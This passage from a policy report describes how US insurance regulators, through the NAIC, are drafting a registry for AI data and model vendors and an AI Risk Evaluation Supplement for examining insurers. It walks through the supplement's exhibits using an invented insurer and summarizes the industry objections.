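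That draft would have required vendors to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. It drew 23 comment letters. Lapham told the group in February that most of the writers supported responsible oversight of AI but thought the draft had flaws, according to NAIC (2026). In *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, Gyger and Bayerle (2026) of the ACLI, the life insurers' association, called a compulsory framework "unnecessary" because the Model Bulletin already has guidance on vendors. However, that guidance is for insurers and does not give regulators direct access to vendors.

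In March 2026, the members agreed to build a registry and to begin with pricing and underwriting, according to NAIC. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that they were also considering narrower triggers for registration. The revised draft, which was open for comment from July 8 to August 5, covers only property and casualty insurance. Lapham said that vendors' models are common and consequential there and that states have experience reviewing them. The draft leaves claims handling, marketing, fraud detection and utilization review for possible later phases, so the framework would not yet cover AI used in decisions about medical care.

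### What a vendor would register, file and attest to

Under the July draft, a vendor is an outside party that supplies data or models for pricing or underwriting without taking on any insurance risk. Data includes the output of another vendor's model, so the framework still covers a company that supplies its model's output to another vendor rather than directly to an insurer. Lapham's explanation in the July NAIC minutes shows what a company that sells roof-condition scores to home insurers, for example, would have to do.

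The company would first join a voluntary multistate registry that the NAIC would host. It would name its owners and responsible officers, describe how it governs its models and data, and list the insurers it supplies. For the roof score, it would document the purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. It would also explain where the data came from, how it handles missing data, and how homeowners can see or correct their records. Regulators could then ask for more, including tests for fairness and bias, and the company would have to answer by set deadlines.

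The score would also have to appear in a rate or underwriting filing. The insurer could include it in its own filing, or the vendor could file it separately and keep the details from its customers. If a state cannot approve a vendor's filing, the material would become part of the insurer's filing, and the insurer would have to show that the resulting rates and decisions are sound. If the vendor did not cooperate, a regulator could bar insurers in that state from using its products.

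Every year, a senior leader at the vendor with relevant technical expertise would attest that the vendor's governance program is in place and effective, and that its data and models comply with insurance law in the states where insurers use them. The vendor would also report material changes as they happen, including the withdrawal of a model. The insurer would remain responsible and would still have to test the score for its own purposes, monitor it and secure access to information by contract.

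### Objections to the framework

The group received 11 letters on the July draft and heard from their writers on August 12. Kristen Abbott of the APCIA called the new version a "meaningful improvement" but doubted that the registry would be voluntary in practice. Her doubt is fair, since a vendor that refuses to cooperate could lose a whole state's market. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute had asked in July why the registry should not be mandatory. McKenney's reason for making it voluntary was that other approaches would seem to need legislation, which might differ from state to state, whereas regulators can set up a voluntary registry themselves.

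The strongest objection concerns the attestation. Laura Panesso of ISO Verisk, a supplier of insurance data and models, said a vendor may not know exactly how a customer uses its product. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which analyzes property risks, added that one insurer could use a model legally while another used it illegally. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that vendors have far more staff than regulators and should take responsibility for what they build. Rehor agreed, provided the vendor attests only to the product as licensed. That limit would be sensible, because the insurer is already responsible for how it uses the product.

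Confidentiality is harder to fix because a state that receives a vendor's documents is subject to open records laws, though the NAIC is not. Under the draft, the NAIC would share confidential material only with states that can legally protect it, and some states would need new statutes to do so. Rehor wanted vendors to have filing duties only where they get the same protection as insurers. He also asked for a materiality threshold, written notice and time to correct problems before a regulator bans a product. Other writers wanted an objective definition of a "material change".

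Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council objected that a public registry would reveal which vendors an insurer uses. McKenney and Stolyarov answered that state rate filings already make this public. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC argued that the framework duplicates existing filings and that her members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. She wanted the group to study what works in the states first, and mentioned a new Arizona category for data and model vendors. Ommen countered that vendors in Iowa and elsewhere file as advisory organizations although they are not really that. Chou asked NAMIC for a specific list of duplications. Block, impatient with the return to basic questions, reminded the meeting that industry and vendors had complained about the lack of a uniform system.

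The regulators also have not decided who would read what vendors submit. In July, Scott Kosnoff of Faegre Drinker asked whether NAIC staff would judge the quality of a vendor's governance or only check that the documents were there. Lapham said this was still open, and agreed with another speaker that the draft describes a repository more than a review process. If nobody read the documents, a registry would still save regulators time when a problem arose, but a vendor's registration would not be evidence that its model was sound.

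The drafting group was to revise the text after the August hearing. Lapham hoped to have it ready for a vote at the Fall National Meeting in November, but said this depended on progress over the next three or four months. In August 2026, the framework was still a draft.

### States that go further

Some states have made their own rules without waiting for the NAIC. Colorado has had its own regulation since November 2023 and amended it in October 2025, according to the NAIC list. Connecticut started from the Model Bulletin and added to it. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) requires an annual certification from insurers based in the state, which Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) identified as a notable departure from the NAIC text. Under the Model Bulletin alone, an insurer might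 not have to vouch for itself until a regulator asked, which could take years.

Connecticut has since proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and insurers would also need ways to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported December 4). The Model Bulletin already includes testing among an insurer's controls but leaves the schedule largely to the company. Halting AI systems is a newer concern and is similar to Imsirovic's advice on AI agents.

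California is still gathering evidence. In November 2026, its insurance department announced a survey asking insurers about their AI, how they govern it and their vendors, with answers due on December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). It also scheduled a public workshop for December 15. The department will use the results to decide whether consumers need further safeguards and whether insurers need new transparency standards or guidance.

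## Examining an insurer's AI: the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

A state that doesn't want to write its own questions for insurers, as California did, can use the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which the working group has been drafting since 2025. The supplement has four questionnaires, called exhibits. An insurer counts its AI systems and lists its models in Exhibit A, describes its AIS Program (its controls on AI) in Exhibit B, gives details of its high-risk models in Exhibit C, and lists the data behind its models in Exhibit D. This section describes version 5.0, which the NAIC prepared for the group's meeting on August 31, 2026.

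The Supplement adds questions to reviews that regulators already carry out, and it has no scores or pass mark. The regulator first decides which company to examine, using the NAIC's existing handbooks for market conduct and financial reviews. The regulator then picks the exhibits, adapts the questions and can stop after any step. For example, an examiner looking into claims handling may learn from Exhibit A that the company uses no AI for claims, and then go back to the ordinary handbook.

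This flexibility lets regulators keep an examination narrow. But the Supplement is optional and each state can rewrite it, so regulators may find it hard to combine answers from different states.

### Exhibit A: counting systems and models

The first part of Exhibit A is a table with 13 rows for business areas, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and reinsurance. In each row, the company enters how many AI systems it uses and how many it added recently. The regulator decides how many months count as recent.

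The company then counts its AI models, which are the components of its AI systems that learn from data. One system can contain several models. The company counts models with a direct consumer impact and models with a material financial impact, and divides each group into GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and everything else. The same model can appear in both groups.

A model has a direct consumer impact if it automates a decision about consumers or suggests an answer to the person deciding. A model that only provides information does not count. For financial impact, the regulator either sets a dollar threshold or lets the company use and explain its own.

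In the second part, the company provides documents, most importantly an inventory of its models. The inventory lists each model's purpose, its effects on consumers and finances, and its inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. The regulator chooses which areas of the business the inventory covers. A company that already keeps an inventory may offer it in place of the whole exhibit.

Fernbrook Auto, an invented insurer, shows how this works. A state examiner is reviewing its claims handling, but wants to see its other uses of AI too. The examiner sets the threshold at $5 million and the period at 12 months. Fernbrook fills in three rows:

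| Area (invented example) | AI systems in use | Added in past 12 months | Models with direct consumer impact | Models with material financial impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratemaking | 1 | 0 | 2 GLMs | 2 GLMs |
| Underwriting | 1 | 0 | 1 other | 0 |
| Claims | 2 | 1 | 1 other | 1 other |

The pricing system contains two GLMs, one for how often drivers have accidents and one for how much the accidents cost. The underwriting model suggests which applicants to decline. In claims, a neural network estimates repair costs from photos, and a newer generative tool summarizes files for adjusters. The summarizer counts as a system but appears in neither model column because it only provides information, although a summary that left out an important fact could still cost a customer money.

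The photo model handles 20,000 claims a year at an average of $1,500. Fernbrook compares the total, $30 million, with the threshold and counts the model as financially material. If it had instead used the cost of a 5% error, $1.5 million, it would have entered zero. The definitions in version 5.0 do not make clear which figure to use. The ACLI, the life insurers' association, wrote in July 2026 that the term "material financial impact" had caused companies "significant confusion" in the previous version. The new definition mostly refers to the threshold.

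### Exhibit B: the insurer's controls

Exhibit B can be completed as a narrative or a checklist. In the narrative, the company describes who runs its AIS Program, what it reports to the board, how it tests systems, including those from vendors, and whether the testers are independent of the developers. For systems that affect consumers, the narrative also covers whether a person is in the loop, how the company finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

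The checklist has 16 topics, including legal compliance, employee training, complaints and vendors' models. For each, the company cites a document and page number, or gives an explanation if its program does not cover the topic. An examiner can check these answers quickly, but a page number only proves that a policy exists. The narrative gives the company more room to describe what it does in practice, but the description can be vague.

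Both forms note that the questions create no new requirements, so a gap is not in itself a violation. Fernbrook has no procedure for identifying complaints caused by AI. The examiner cannot fine it for that alone, but adds the narrative question about human involvement. Fernbrook answers that the photo model sends offers below $3,000 without an adjuster, and the examiner decides to continue to Exhibit C.

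### Exhibit C: high-risk models

Exhibit C has 15 items on each model. The company reports who built the model, whether the company can modify it, its limitations, how the company tests it and the date of the last test. The company also describes how it checks that the model complies with insurance law and, where the law allows, any action authorities have taken over the model's use.

The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk". In December 2025, the working group accepted wording from the Committee of Annuity Insurers that acknowledged this reliance on the insurer's criteria, according to the NAIC minutes. The wording also let regulators ask how a company assesses risk.

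The definition of inherent risk makes this reliance more worrying. Version 5.0 takes the definition from financial examinations, where inherent risk means the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. A model that underpays customers may save the insurer money, so a company that followed the definition literally could rate it low-risk. The main safeguard is the inventory, which also includes low-rated models and their effects on consumers. An examiner can request Exhibit C for any of these models, but needs the time and expertise to question the company's rating.

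Fernbrook rates its photo model as high-risk. A vendor built it, and Fernbrook cannot modify it. Fernbrook last tested the model 14 months ago, before the vendor's latest update. The examiner asks for a new comparison of the model's estimates with final repair bills. On average the estimates are 2% too low, but for cars more than ten years old they are 11% too low, or $165 on a $1,500 repair.

Exhibit C alone would not have produced those figures. It requires a company to discuss its testing, including tests for unfair discrimination, but not to report the results, the groups it compared, or its error and denial rates. The health insurers that tested for bias without inferring race could all report on this form that they test. A company could answer every item truthfully without revealing a bad result, so examiners should probably ask for the test reports routinely.

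### Exhibit D: the data

Exhibit D lists 25 kinds of data, from weather and driving behavior to income, social media, facial recognition and race. The company explains how its models use each kind, including in training and testing, and whether the data comes from its own records or a named vendor. Regulators can drop rows that don't suit the line of business. They can also ask for a data dictionary, which defines each variable.

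Fernbrook reports that the photo model was trained on a vendor's images and on Fernbrook's own vehicle records and past repair bills. The model also uses ZIP codes to adjust for local labor costs. That reason is plausible, but a ZIP code can be a proxy for race or income. Exhibit D lists the variable but not how much it changes an estimate. The examiner could measure the effect by having Fernbrook run the same claims with different ZIP codes. The state's claims-settlement rules and the ordinary examination determine whether the shortfall on older cars breaks the law.

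The ACLI wants the group to delete Exhibit D, which it considers burdensome and thinks overlaps with the NAIC's work on outside vendors. Failing that, it wants the exhibit limited to high-risk models. The regulators kept the exhibit without that limit, but staff removed a column that required companies to name the models again for every kind of data. The overlap argument is weak for now because the July draft of the vendor framework applies only to pricing and underwriting, so it would not cover Fernbrook's claims model.

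### The drafts and the pilot

The working group discussed the tool on July 16, 2025 (NAIC, 2025), and the NAIC took comments on the first draft until September 5. Version 2.0 followed on November 5. On December 7, the group reviewed the introduction and Exhibit A line by line, and it scheduled two online meetings in February 2026 for the other exhibits. States tried out Version 4.0.

The pilot began in March 2026 with California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Regulators planned to concentrate on insurers based in their own states, according to the NAIC minutes for February, but each state decided for itself. Some used the questions in an examination they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The states planned to compare notes monthly (NAIC, 2026) but ended up meeting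 nearly every week.

The number of companies is less clear. JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup* described a plan to work with "several state insurance departments", but the plan's structure was still undecided. The NAIC's later documents give only the number of states.

Few results from the pilot have been published. Nicole Crockett of Florida told the August meeting that the pilot had been effective because the states collaborated closely. An earlier update, in NAIC (2026), reported that states could tailor the tool to individual companies and listed clearer language on materiality and on Exhibit A among the improvements. Companies had until September 30 to answer a survey about their experience. Version 5.0 draws partly on the first responses, but the August materials include neither the survey's results nor the number of companies that replied.

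Staff listed the changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Exhibit A now distinguishes systems from models, separates the types of model, and includes an explicit request for the inventory, which version 4.0 had only implied. Exhibit B has new questions on explainability and vendors' models. These changes suggest that companies had the most trouble working out what to count. Nothing published so far shows whether companies' answers helped a regulator find harm to consumers.

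### Objections to a compulsory pilot

Eight trade associations representing life, health, property, annuity and reinsurance companies had objected to the pilot before it began. In their letter of December 5, 2025, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC, and RAA, 2025), they called it "one-sided, voluntary for regulators while compulsory for companies". The pilot had no fixed duration, and a company could apparently face penalties for what it disclosed. The associations wanted voluntary participation, a promise to use the answers only to improve the tool, the names of the states involved, and another round of comment before the pilot started. They pointed out that the NAIC had run voluntary pilots before, including one in 2014 for insurers' assessments of their own risk and solvency.

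The regulators met some of these demands. They named the states, planned an end date in September and discussed a revised draft in public before starting. They did not promise immunity, and the February plan left states free to take other regulatory action on AI. States relied on their examination powers to collect the answers. *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, advises treating a request partly as a "de facto early exam-style inquiry".

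Volunteers would probably have been the insurers with the best controls, so regulators would have learned little about how the form works with other insurers. But a company that fears a penalty has a reason to answer narrowly, and narrow answers are a poor test of a questionnaire that relies on self-reporting.

### Scope, repeated requests and confidentiality

In December, the regulators refused the ACLI's request to exclude algorithms that make no autonomous decisions. Dan Bumpus of Virginia pointed out that the Model Bulletin already defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy. The refusal makes sense, because a hurried reviewer may not question the software's output.

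The ACLI had more success with its request to concentrate on direct effects. Jamie Walker of Texas warned that indirect risks can add up, but agreed that the pilot should focus on direct ones. Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative, opposed a firm line between the two because a risk can move from one category to the other. Version 5.0 has such a line, and Fernbrook's summarizer falls on the indirect side.

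Some of the ACLI's other suggestions appear in version 5.0 almost as written. In July it asked for a definition of "AI model", the removal of an unused term and a narrower "other" category in Exhibit A, and version 5.0 makes all three changes. The rows for legal compliance and services to agents, which the ACLI wanted to strike or narrow, are gone. The ACLI also asked the regulators to label which questions belong to market conduct examinations and which to financial ones, but they did not.

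Insurers that operate in many states worried about answering the same questions repeatedly. The ACLI proposed that regulators accept any submission from the past 12 months. Bumpus objected that a company's operations can change quickly, and the group settled on wording that says regulators "may" accept an earlier answer if it is still current and applicable. A national insurer can therefore argue against duplicate requests but has no right to refuse them.

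David Snyder of the APCIA said confidentiality was one of the most important issues for property and casualty insurers. Examination laws generally protect what a company hands over, he said, but in many states the rules for rate filings do not. The group removed references to product reviews and form filings. It did not cite a specific model law on confidentiality because, as Block noted, not every state has adopted it. Under version 5.0, regulators should cite their legal authority and the relevant confidentiality statutes when they request information. That authority can be something other than an examination law, so an insurer that receives the Supplement as a stand-alone questionnaire should check what the request cites.

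### Whether GLMs belong

The regulators had excluded GLMs from an earlier draft, as Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, pointed out in December. In its July 21, 2026, letter, the ACLI asked the group to exclude them again, along with generalized additive models, a related type that can fit curves. It argued that these models are transparent and that insurers and regulators already know how to oversee them. It also cited the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which had concluded that the models' risks come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from their structure.

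The European finding supports including GLMs at least as strongly as excluding them, because most of the Supplement covers governance and business practices. Transparency isn't enough reason to exclude them either, since an examiner can see exactly how much a ZIP code adds to a premium in a GLM, and the surcharge may still be unfair. If Fernbrook could leave out its GLMs, Exhibit A would omit its pricing models, which affect all its customers. The ACLI's better argument is that including GLMs could duplicate work, since some regulators already review them in rate filings.

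The day after the ACLI's letter, the working group heard a panel from actuarial organizations on GLMs and AI governance. Version 5.0, released less than six weeks later, includes GLMs and describes them as a machine learning technique that can cause unfair discrimination. Insurers still have to count them, but in separate columns, so a regulator who sees that a company uses only GLMs can decide to end the inquiry there.

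The ACLI also wanted to exclude fixed formulas and rule-based systems. The definition of an AI system remains broad, but the definition of an AI model now requires that it learn from data. A scorecard that employees wrote by hand would probably not qualify as an AI model, but a GLM does because a computer estimates its coefficients from past results.

### Whether the group has adopted it

Under the August timetable, version 5.0 would be open for comment for 30 days in September and version 6.0 for 14 days in October, and the group would consider version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting. On October 30, the NAIC web page listed public discussions of the Supplement on October 8 and November 2, and the national meeting session on November 16.

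There is no confirmed record of what the members decided at those three meetings, or of a vote to adopt the Supplement. The last documented version is 5.0, prepared for the August 31 meeting. An insurer that receives the Supplement should ask its regulator which version the state is using.
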